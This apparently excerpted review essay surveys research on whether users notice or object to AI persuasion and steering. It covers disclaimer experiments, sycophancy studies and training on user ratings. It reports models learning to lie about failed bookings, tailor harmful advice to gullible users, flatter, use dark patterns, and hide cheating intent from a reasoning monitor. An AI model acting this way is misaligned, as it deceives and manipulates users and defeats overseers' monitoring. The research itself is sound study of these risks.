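There is some evidence that people's reports of being influenced are informative. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI arguments, people who considered themselves less expert on a topic reported more influence, and their behaviour showed that they were more susceptible. They were right as a group, though they may not have known exactly how far their views had moved.

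Participants may also have shifted their answers to please the researchers. Jakesch and colleagues think this is unlikely, because only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and most said they hadn't noticed a slant. The second reason is weaker, since someone who wanted to please the researchers might also have been too polite to call their assistant biased. Williams-Ceci and colleagues guarded against this problem better by hiding the important questions among unrelated ones and, in their second experiment, collecting participants' original opinions weeks earlier.

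These experiments also don't show how long the changes last. Most of them measured opinions soon after people used the AI, and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation might disappear within days. People would then have less reason to complain, unless they had bought something or voted in the meantime. But repeated use could renew the shift or add to it.

People often don't follow the AI. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and moved in the opposite direction to its stance in 19.3%. Some of the movement away happened because people often misunderstood the AI's position. These users could complain that an AI was pushing a view it had argued against.

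*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model argued for one side of a decision about public policy, investments or health supplements, and the researchers compared it with one-sided information cards. It was most effective on investments and least on health. When the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, people discussing health were less likely than people who had read the cards to become firmer in their views.

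The health cards were unusually persuasive, which explains some of that result. But people in the health experiments, where the model had the least influence, also rated it as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than people in the other two areas did. Similarly, the people most annoyed by the identity-theft offer were those who had turned it down.

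## Does telling people about the influence bring objections back?

Many people in the chatbot and writing experiments didn't object to the steering because they didn't know about it. The obvious remedy is to tell them. If they then resist or complain, they hadn't objected earlier because they hadn't noticed the influence. If they carry on as before, either the warning failed or they don't mind the influence.

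### The disclaimer that changed nothing

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that people behaved as they had before. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions. For each one, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

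Writers edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various effects of AI assistance.

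| How the AI changed readers' impressions | Size of the change (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme political opinions | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers didn't want to seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that made them seem that way. The AI's help also made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against what the writers said about themselves. This suggests that the paragraphs weren't simply expressing stronger opinions the writers already held.

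In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to dismiss a pop-up disclaimer before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One disclaimer covered two effects writers disliked, seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds. Another covered two effects they liked, and a third covered all four. No disclaimer significantly changed how often people edited or preferred the AI's paragraph.

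Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept the distortion. Writers may be putting up with it for the sake of clearer writing. This is plausible, but the disclaimer said that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", so a writer could believe it and still think their own paragraph was fine. A shift of four or five points is hard to see in a single paragraph. With only 150 to 185 writers in each group, the study could also have missed a change of about six percentage points in how often people preferred the AI's version.

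### Less distortion, less approval

The researchers also tried to stop the AI from making writers seem more extreme. Instructing it to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce this, so they used reward models trained on the readers' ratings. The AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's list of reasons. One reward model predicted how extreme each candidate would seem, and another predicted how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system then picked the candidate whose prediction best matched the writer's, with a heavier penalty for making the writer seem more extreme than for making them seem more moderate.

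This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Writers may have missed the clarity and confidence of the original paragraphs more than their extremity. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find them confident and clear, and choosing less extreme paragraphs removed about 27% of the AI's boost to both qualities. Whatever the reason, a developer who chose between the two versions by user preference would keep the one that distorted people's opinions more.

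### Naming the tactic and the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a much more specific warning on people who were seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the tactics used so far.

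These labels reduced the average movement towards the harmful belief by 78%. People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02 in the group without labels.

Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and hidden aim it would use, if any, and the interface took its labels from that plan. The researchers also tried labelling replies from the conversation text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs only slightly better than chance. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate labels can help, but the researchers had no reliable way to produce them for a chatbot whose plans they couldn't read.

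Labels also need to give people new information. In the pilot with the more blatant chatbot, participants who had already recognised its intent were less interested in opening the labels.

The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages sent by people in the labelled group. Some messages fell into more than one category.

| What the message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% |
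| Disputed the advice itself | 28.4% |
| Tried to redirect the chatbot, such as by asking for other options | 24.0% |
| Expressed a feeling, such as disbelief or unease | 7.0% |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

One person told the chatbot "it feels like you are steering me", but such messages were rare. People disputed the chatbot's advice about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Only 13 messages were openly hostile. A developer who searched these conversations for accusations or anger would miss most of the resistance.

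The table can't show whether the labels made people push back more, because the researchers didn't sort the messages of people who weren't shown labels. It also includes messages sent before the first notice appeared. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

### "This is an AI" and "this AI wants to change your mind"

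*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) has the best comparison of a general and a specific warning. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Some saw no label, others saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and the rest saw the badge along with the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions.

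The chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when there was no label, 13.1 points when there was only a badge, and 6.3 points when people knew its aim and instructions. Nearly 98% of those who saw only the badge remembered it, so inattention doesn't explain why it failed to reduce the chatbot's influence. But the badge added almost no information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The pilot users in the other experiment had ignored their labels for much the same reason.

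People who knew the aim rated the chatbot as more manipulative, argued against it more in their heads, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But they were not significantly angrier, and average anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 compared with 3.0). A developer who tracked only anger and usage would have seen no sign that these people disapproved.

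### Resisting without reporting

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at fixed points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative. Participants could easily report steering by flagging any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

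For one group, an animated dog barked whenever a separate AI detected a dark pattern, and a message prompted the user to think about it. This group followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. But 80% of all participants never flagged a dark pattern, and the median flagging rate was zero in every group.

Flattery was especially hard to catch. Participants flagged only 4.0% of the flattering messages but followed 77.0% of the suggestions that came with them.

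More demanding warnings did not work better. When people had to write a response to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings. Briefing people about dark patterns beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance either. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

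The detector used only the conversation, so it didn't need access to the chatbot's plans. But the researchers had given it definitions of the same five dark patterns they had told the chatbot to use. With an ordinary chatbot, the people setting up a detector wouldn't know in advance which tactics to expect.

### Warnings about mistakes

When a question has a correct answer, people can check the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. The researchers then had people classify 25 more samples without the AI to test whether they had picked up its bias.

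In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. While the AI was helping, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong, the second group 20%, and a group given neither figure 29%. Stressing errors seems to have helped, but the difference between the 13% and the 20% was not statistically significant.

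The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples the AI got wrong.

| | With the AI's help | Afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: warned | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second experiment: not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third experiment: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: not warned | 35% | 24% |
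| Third experiment: never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it barely reduced errors while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence of protection.

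Most people noticed that the AI made mistakes, whether or not anyone had warned them. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned group and 82% of the unwarned group said so when asked. In the third, the figures were about 85% and 81%. Many therefore knew the AI was unreliable but still followed some of its bad advice.

### What makes a warning work?

The studies differ in how specific their warnings were, whether the AI had an agenda and whether people could check its answers.

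| What people learned | Did the AI have an agenda? | Could people check? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme (Röttger and colleagues) | No | No | None detected |
| This is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Partly | Almost none |
| The AI's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Partly | Halved persuasion |
| Each tactic and the aim behind it (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | Yes | Partly | Cut belief shift by 78% |
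| A dark pattern has just appeared (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Reduced compliance by 18 percentage points |
| AI can be biased and wrong (Vicente and Matute) | No | Yes | Helped in one experiment, barely in the other |

Whether people could check the answer doesn't explain which warnings worked. The tissue samples were the easiest to check, since people without the AI got nearly all of them right, but the warning about them had mixed results. Warnings worked better in two experiments on beliefs and political opinions, where there was often no correct answer to look up.

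Specific warnings generally worked better. The strongest evidence is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's comparison, because everyone in it talked to the same chatbot. But their specific warning also revealed that the chatbot had an agenda and orders to hide it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of learning about a hostile or self-interested aim. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why "Sponsored" labels on books didn't make their shopping chatbot's persuasion obvious. The labels identified the sponsored books but didn't reveal that the chatbot was arguing for them.

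Suspicion about an AI's motives may alone be enough to make people object. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which short messages suggested that ChatGPT was biased towards the party a person opposed. The messages made it 28% less successful at correcting people's beliefs and made people push back more, even though the researchers had told the model to be truthful. Warnings can therefore also lead people to object to influence they might welcome on reflection.

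Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested deliberately biased writing assistants, and telling people about the bias didn't reduce the shift in their views, so an agenda isn't the whole explanation either. People may treat a writing assistant as a tool and a chatbot as someone trying to persuade them. They also lose little by rejecting a manipulative chatbot's advice, whereas rejecting an AI's paragraph means giving up writing they like. These explanations are guesses, because no study here varied the AI's aim while keeping the warning equally specific.

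The most effective warnings are also of limited use to a developer who wants to discover unwanted influence, because somebody must already know a chatbot's aim to tell users about it. A company that has given its chatbot a sales target could disclose that target, but a company that has accidentally trained its chatbot to flatter people may have nothing to disclose until it finds the problem some other way.

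### If people know and still accept it

The writers who saw disclaimers had at least heard about the distortion, and they kept choosing the AI's paragraphs. If influence is unwanted only when people would object after understanding it, this influence may not have been unwanted.

Writers' stated preferences suggest that the influence was unwanted. When asked about extremity separately, most said they didn't want it. Their choice of paragraph doesn't show that they liked the extremity, because it came together with clarity and confidence. On this view, a developer should try to remove the extremity even if users keep choosing paragraphs that contain it.

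But people can easily reject a drawback when nobody mentions what they would have to give up to avoid it. The question about extremity involved no such trade-off, whereas the choice between paragraphs did. Writers may have been willing to seem slightly more extreme in order to seem much better informed. If so, respecting their choice would mean letting them make that trade-off, much as people may knowingly stay with a default. A developer who quietly gave them less extreme paragraphs would override their decision, and they would like the results less.

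The strength of this argument depends on how much people were told. The disclaimer didn't specify how much more extreme writers would seem, or which sentences were responsible. Writers could edit the text, but they had to find the problem themselves. A better test would show each writer how readers rated both of their paragraphs, then offer a third version that was equally clear but no more extreme than their own. If writers still chose the more extreme version, that would be good evidence that they wanted to sound more extreme, whereas switching would show that they had only been tolerating it.

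The case for respecting people's choices is stronger for the persuasive chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. People who had read its instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position. They knew it was meant to change their minds, and it gave them reasons they could weigh. If its facts were accurate, much of the remaining influence may have been ordinary persuasion.

Evidence that people accept the influence is weaker when it shows only that they kept talking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* warns against treating ordinary engagement as consent to being persuaded. Its participants had to send at least seven messages, so some may have stayed only to finish the study. Outside an experiment, people may stay because they are lonely or curious, or because they need an answer.

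A writer also can't accept influence on behalf of the people who read the text. In two further studies, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs made readers trust the writer more with real money and moved their opinions further than the writers' own paragraphs did. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions by an extra 2.87 points out of 100 when the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, but were no more persuasive than the originals when it had changed those impressions only a little. Nobody told these readers that an AI might have been involved, so they had no reason to complain about one.

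## What happens when systems are trained on user approval?

Training a system on user approval can remove influence that annoys people while keeping or strengthening influence they like or don't notice. OpenAI's April 2025 update was an early sign of this, because user ratings probably helped make the model more flattering. Later evidence comes from ratings of real conversations, experiments on flattery and training runs with simulated users.

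### Approval for conversations that could mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would do one of these things.

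About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was even less common. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

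Users put up little resistance in these conversations. Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by agreeing with what they already believed. Most of these users asked for more agreement and built on it, and few checked whether the belief was true. People who asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was "toxic", rarely disputed the answer.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to rated conversations in general. This was true whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

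Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it, and came back to tell Claude it had been a mistake. The researchers' summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when someone had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average, and most of these people went on believing it.

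The ratings are low partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. They would not have counted someone who regretted a message but never told Claude. Even so, the contrast suggests that ratings reflect unwanted influence only after people discover it, and many never do.

Sharma and colleagues give several reasons to interpret the ratings cautiously. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less agreeable reply. The people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the language models that sorted the conversations made some mistakes. Users may also have a lasting wish to defer to AI, in which case some would approve of these conversations on reflection.

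### Flattery that sounds objective

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For some people the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved.

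People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher.

Many people described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called the sycophantic and critical versions objective at the same rate. One reason may be that models rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that their actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand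 the true dynamics" of the relationship.

ChatGPT users recognised flattery in April 2025, when it was much cruder. But Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic. Such a user might find a compliment irritating and still decide not to apologise.

Another of the experiments shows that lower approval doesn't guarantee less influence. The researchers gave people identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much.

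The experiments compared flattery with replies that told people they were in the wrong, which few people enjoy hearing, so the results don't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiments included no neutral version for comparison, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement anyway. The participants also only said they would come back, so nobody knows how many would have.

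### What a penalty on complaints selects for

A company can end up with influence that nobody complains about without intending to hide anything. Suppose it chooses between designs by how much each one raises sales, minus a penalty for the complaints it causes:

score = extra sales − w × extra complaints

The weight w is the number of sales the company would give up to avoid one complaint. The experiment with the fake identity-theft plan provides figures for two designs. Compared with the plain offer, the mild design raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points and angry comments by 0.39 points. The aggressive design raised acceptance by 30.6 points and angry comments by 7.12. The two designs score the same when

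14.5 − 0.39w = 30.6 − 7.12w

which gives w = 16.1 ÷ 6.73, or about 2.4. The plain offer always scores zero, because the other two are measured against it.

| Weight on complaints (w) | Plain offer | Mild design | Aggressive design | Company picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.5 | 30.6 | Aggressive |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 23.5 | Aggressive |
| 3 | 0 | 13.3 | 9.2 | Mild |
| 10 | 0 | 10.6 | −40.6 | Mild |
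| 40 | 0 | −1.1 | −254.2 | Plain |

A company that would give up three sales to avoid one complaint therefore replaces the aggressive design with the mild one. Angry comments then fall almost to the plain offer's level, while acceptance stays more than twice as high as for the plain offer.

The penalty helps somewhat by preventing about half of the extra acceptances, but the other half now produces almost no complaints. On these figures, the company would return to the plain offer only if avoiding one complaint mattered more to it than making 37 sales.

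The figure of 37 is very uncertain, because the mild design's extra 0.39 points of anger are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the design causes no extra anger, no penalty on complaints, however large, will make the company drop it. But the experiment could also have missed a real increase. If the groups were about the same size, the true difference could be as much as three points, and the company would then return to the plain offer at a weight of about five.

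Of the chatbot replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested, the "one more thing" hook was the most effective at keeping users in the chat, and it caused no significant backlash. The company wouldn't have to trade engagement against complaints, so training would probably favor this hook however heavily complaints were weighted.

The experiments on dark patterns and farewells suggest that some effective tactics annoy almost nobody. If every effective tactic annoyed people, a penalty on complaints would work well, because a company could reduce complaints only by reducing its influence. A company that tests many versions is more likely to find a tactic that works without annoying people, and a training run can compare thousands of replies without anyone examining why some succeed.

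### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model can learn from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training and already behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly training on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst.

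Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It told a chef recovering from a heroin addiction that "a small hit" before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, it told the user it had booked the table.

The booking example shows how complaints can make a system less honest. Users couldn't see that the booking had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. Their displeasure was natural, but it trained the model to lie about failed bookings.

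The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful advice about their personal problems. Using notes on each user's character, the model learned to give such advice to those users and to behave properly with almost everyone else. In one example, a man called Mateo said he had lost his temper with his staff and his wife. If the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. If they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him his wife should be more submissive.

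Complaints would be a poor defence against a model like this. The people it manipulates are the ones who give it good ratings, and other users never see how it treats them. Bystanders helped expose ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because they could reproduce it, but a bystander who tested this model would probably get sensible advice and see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

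The other safeguard used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the manipulation subtler. The model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested a short film or a trailer first. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might remember this reply as thoughtful advice.

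These experiments show what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users who rewarded bad advice. The model was also much smaller than the ones most people use. But the simulation's lack of realism is less reassuring given the 2% result, because only a few real users would need to reward harmful replies.

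At about the same time, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provided some evidence from real people. It studied training on the judgements of human evaluators, which, as Williams and colleagues describe it, can teach a model to convince people that it is correct when it is wrong. The setting was less dramatic than heroin or organ transplants, but a paid evaluator is usually harder for a model to exploit than a user, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer.

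OpenAI's April 2025 update then showed that a similar problem could reach a product with hundreds of millions of users. More recently, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would prefer disempowering ones. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the reward model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So the reward model didn't have the bias that raw user ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies.

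At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Anyone who judged it by the written reasoning alone would have thought the penalty had worked. Similarly, a company that counts complaints could think its model had stopped steering users when the steering had only become harder to notice.

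### Are newer systems more persuasive?

If complaints are becoming a weaker safeguard, it matters whether unwanted AI influence is also increasing. Newer models seem to be more persuasive overall, but the increase isn't steady from one model to the next.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, a model built with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.8 points further on a 100-point scale. But size had no reliable effect among models that companies had trained in their own ways.

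The training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text seems to matter more than the model's size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. The March version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

Judging by its date, the March version is probably the one OpenAI went back to after users complained about the April update. If it is the same model, a version that attracted few complaints was noticeably better at persuading people than an earlier one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. But the researchers had told both versions to be persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show that either one steered people who were using ChatGPT normally.

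The same researchers showed that a developer can deliberately select for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

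*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that a group of newer models was more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found no clear difference for older models. This is some evidence of a trend, though results from separate studies are hard to compare. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

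In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), recent models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

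The AI's advantage seemed to come mainly from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it moved opinions 4.2 points less and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. People also enjoyed those conversations less, by 6.4 points out of 100. A developer who chose the version people enjoyed more would therefore also have chosen the more persuasive one.

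Much of this could be ordinary persuasion, since the AI was giving people reasons they could weigh. But people weren't very good at weighing them. They were barely more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Users are unlikely to complain about false claims that they regard as useful information.

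In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but people who talk to a chatbot every day have many chances to be persuaded again. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last or build up.

No study seems to have measured complaints and influence together across several generations of models. Sharma and colleagues come closest, because their rated conversations cover a year in which Anthropic released several new models. Over that year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

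The cause of the rise is unclear. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback. Better models could also have produced the rise by making fewer simple mistakes for users to rate, which would leave conversations about personal matters as a larger share of the ratings. The comparison of ratings also combines the whole year, so it can't show whether users came to like such conversations more over time. The idea that complaints fall as influence grows is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has properly tested it.

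### Other reasons for a company to hold back

The calculation with w only counts complaints that arrive when the company is choosing a design. But customers who feel cheated may leave months later or warn their friends. A company can also ask people how satisfied they are after a month as well as after a minute. Companies care about their reputation too, which probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw its April update.

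Delayed costs like these can reverse the company's choice. For every 1,000 people, the mild design brings in 145 more customers than the plain offer. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of them later cancel in anger and each cancellation costs the company as much as it earns from two sales. The company keeps about 73 extra sales but loses the equivalent of 145, so it would do better with the plain offer even if nobody had complained at first.

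Ratings of Claude conversations offer some evidence that developers would learn something from delayed reactions that immediate ratings miss. Users gave fewer thumbs-up ratings once they regretted a message they had sent. If simulated users had rated a booking only after arriving at the restaurant, the model would presumably have learned not to lie about it.

But delayed reactions help only if people eventually discover the influence and connect it with the product. An unexpected charge or a missing reservation makes that easy. Someone who decided not to apologise to a friend after talking to a sycophantic chatbot may never find out how the apology would have gone. If the friendship ends, they will probably blame the friend rather than the chatbot.

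The influence can also raise long-term satisfaction. Many people who defended GPT-4o had used it for a long time and felt attached to it, and they would probably have ranked among OpenAI's happiest customers in a survey. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because it makes people want to come back. That may be too pessimistic, since their participants saw only one reply or had only one conversation, and constant agreement could become tiresome after a few months. Companies could check this by comparing how long people keep using more and less sycophantic versions of the same model.

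Developers also don't have to train on user approval alone. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often use training data based on written descriptions of how a model should behave. This lets a company reward a chatbot for telling people they are wrong, even if users dislike it. But the company has to know which behaviour to describe, and OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy when it approved the April update.

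## Can experiments measure steering that nobody reports?

An experiment can detect steering that none of its participants notice if it chooses at random who uses the system. Suppose a chatbot makes its users slightly more favourable to a new tax. No user could tell that the chatbot had this effect, because people also change their minds about taxes after watching the news or getting a pay rise. But if a company picks the users at random, these other influences affect users and non-users about equally. If a large group of users then ends up two points more favourable than an equally large group of non-users, the chatbot is the likely cause.

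This comparison doesn't require anyone to notice the influence, object to it or report it, which are the steps where complaints get lost. The analyst also already knows which feature to blame. Piccardi and colleagues used this approach when they reordered people's feeds on X, and found that it changed participants' feelings towards the other party, although they hardly noticed anything.

Companies already run experiments of this kind. OpenAI A/B tested its April 2025 update, but the test measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, not whether their opinions changed.

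### A holdout test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether giving its chatbot a memory of past conversations changes users' political opinions. It could keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users without the feature:

1. Before the launch, the company randomly assigns each user to the memory group or the holdout group.
2. A polling firm asks people in both groups for their opinions on several issues. It mixes in unrelated questions so that people don't guess the purpose.
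3. The company turns on memory for the first group only and leaves it on for six months.
4. The polling firm asks the same questions again without mentioning the chatbot. It also contacts people who have stopped using the product.
5. An analyst compares how far average opinion moved in each group.

A final survey inside the chatbot would miss everyone who had left, and some may have left because of the steering. It could also prompt people to give the answers they think the company wants. Jakesch and colleagues reduced a similar risk by not asking their main question about social media straight after the writing task. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, participants first answered distractor questions, then rated their beliefs on a slider from 0 to 100, which picks up smaller shifts than a scale with a few options. But both studies measured beliefs in the same session in which people used the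 AI, whereas a holdout test can measure them months later.

The analyst has to keep people in their original groups, including those who never use the memory feature. People who choose to use it may differ from those who don't, so leaving out the non-users would undo the random assignment. But if only half of the memory group uses the feature, the effect averaged over the whole group is half as large, and the company needs four times as many people to detect it.

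The result also depends on what the holdout group gets instead. In this example both groups have the chatbot, so the test would miss any steering that happens without memory.

### How many people does it take?

Researchers often design an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Let d be the size of the effect in standard deviations and n the number of people in each group. Chance alone makes the difference between the two group averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that amount. For an 80% chance of reaching this threshold, the true effect has to be larger by another 0.84 times, or 2.8 times in total. So

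d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The last column of the table shows how many people, on balance, would switch sides on an evenly split issue if opinions followed a bell curve.

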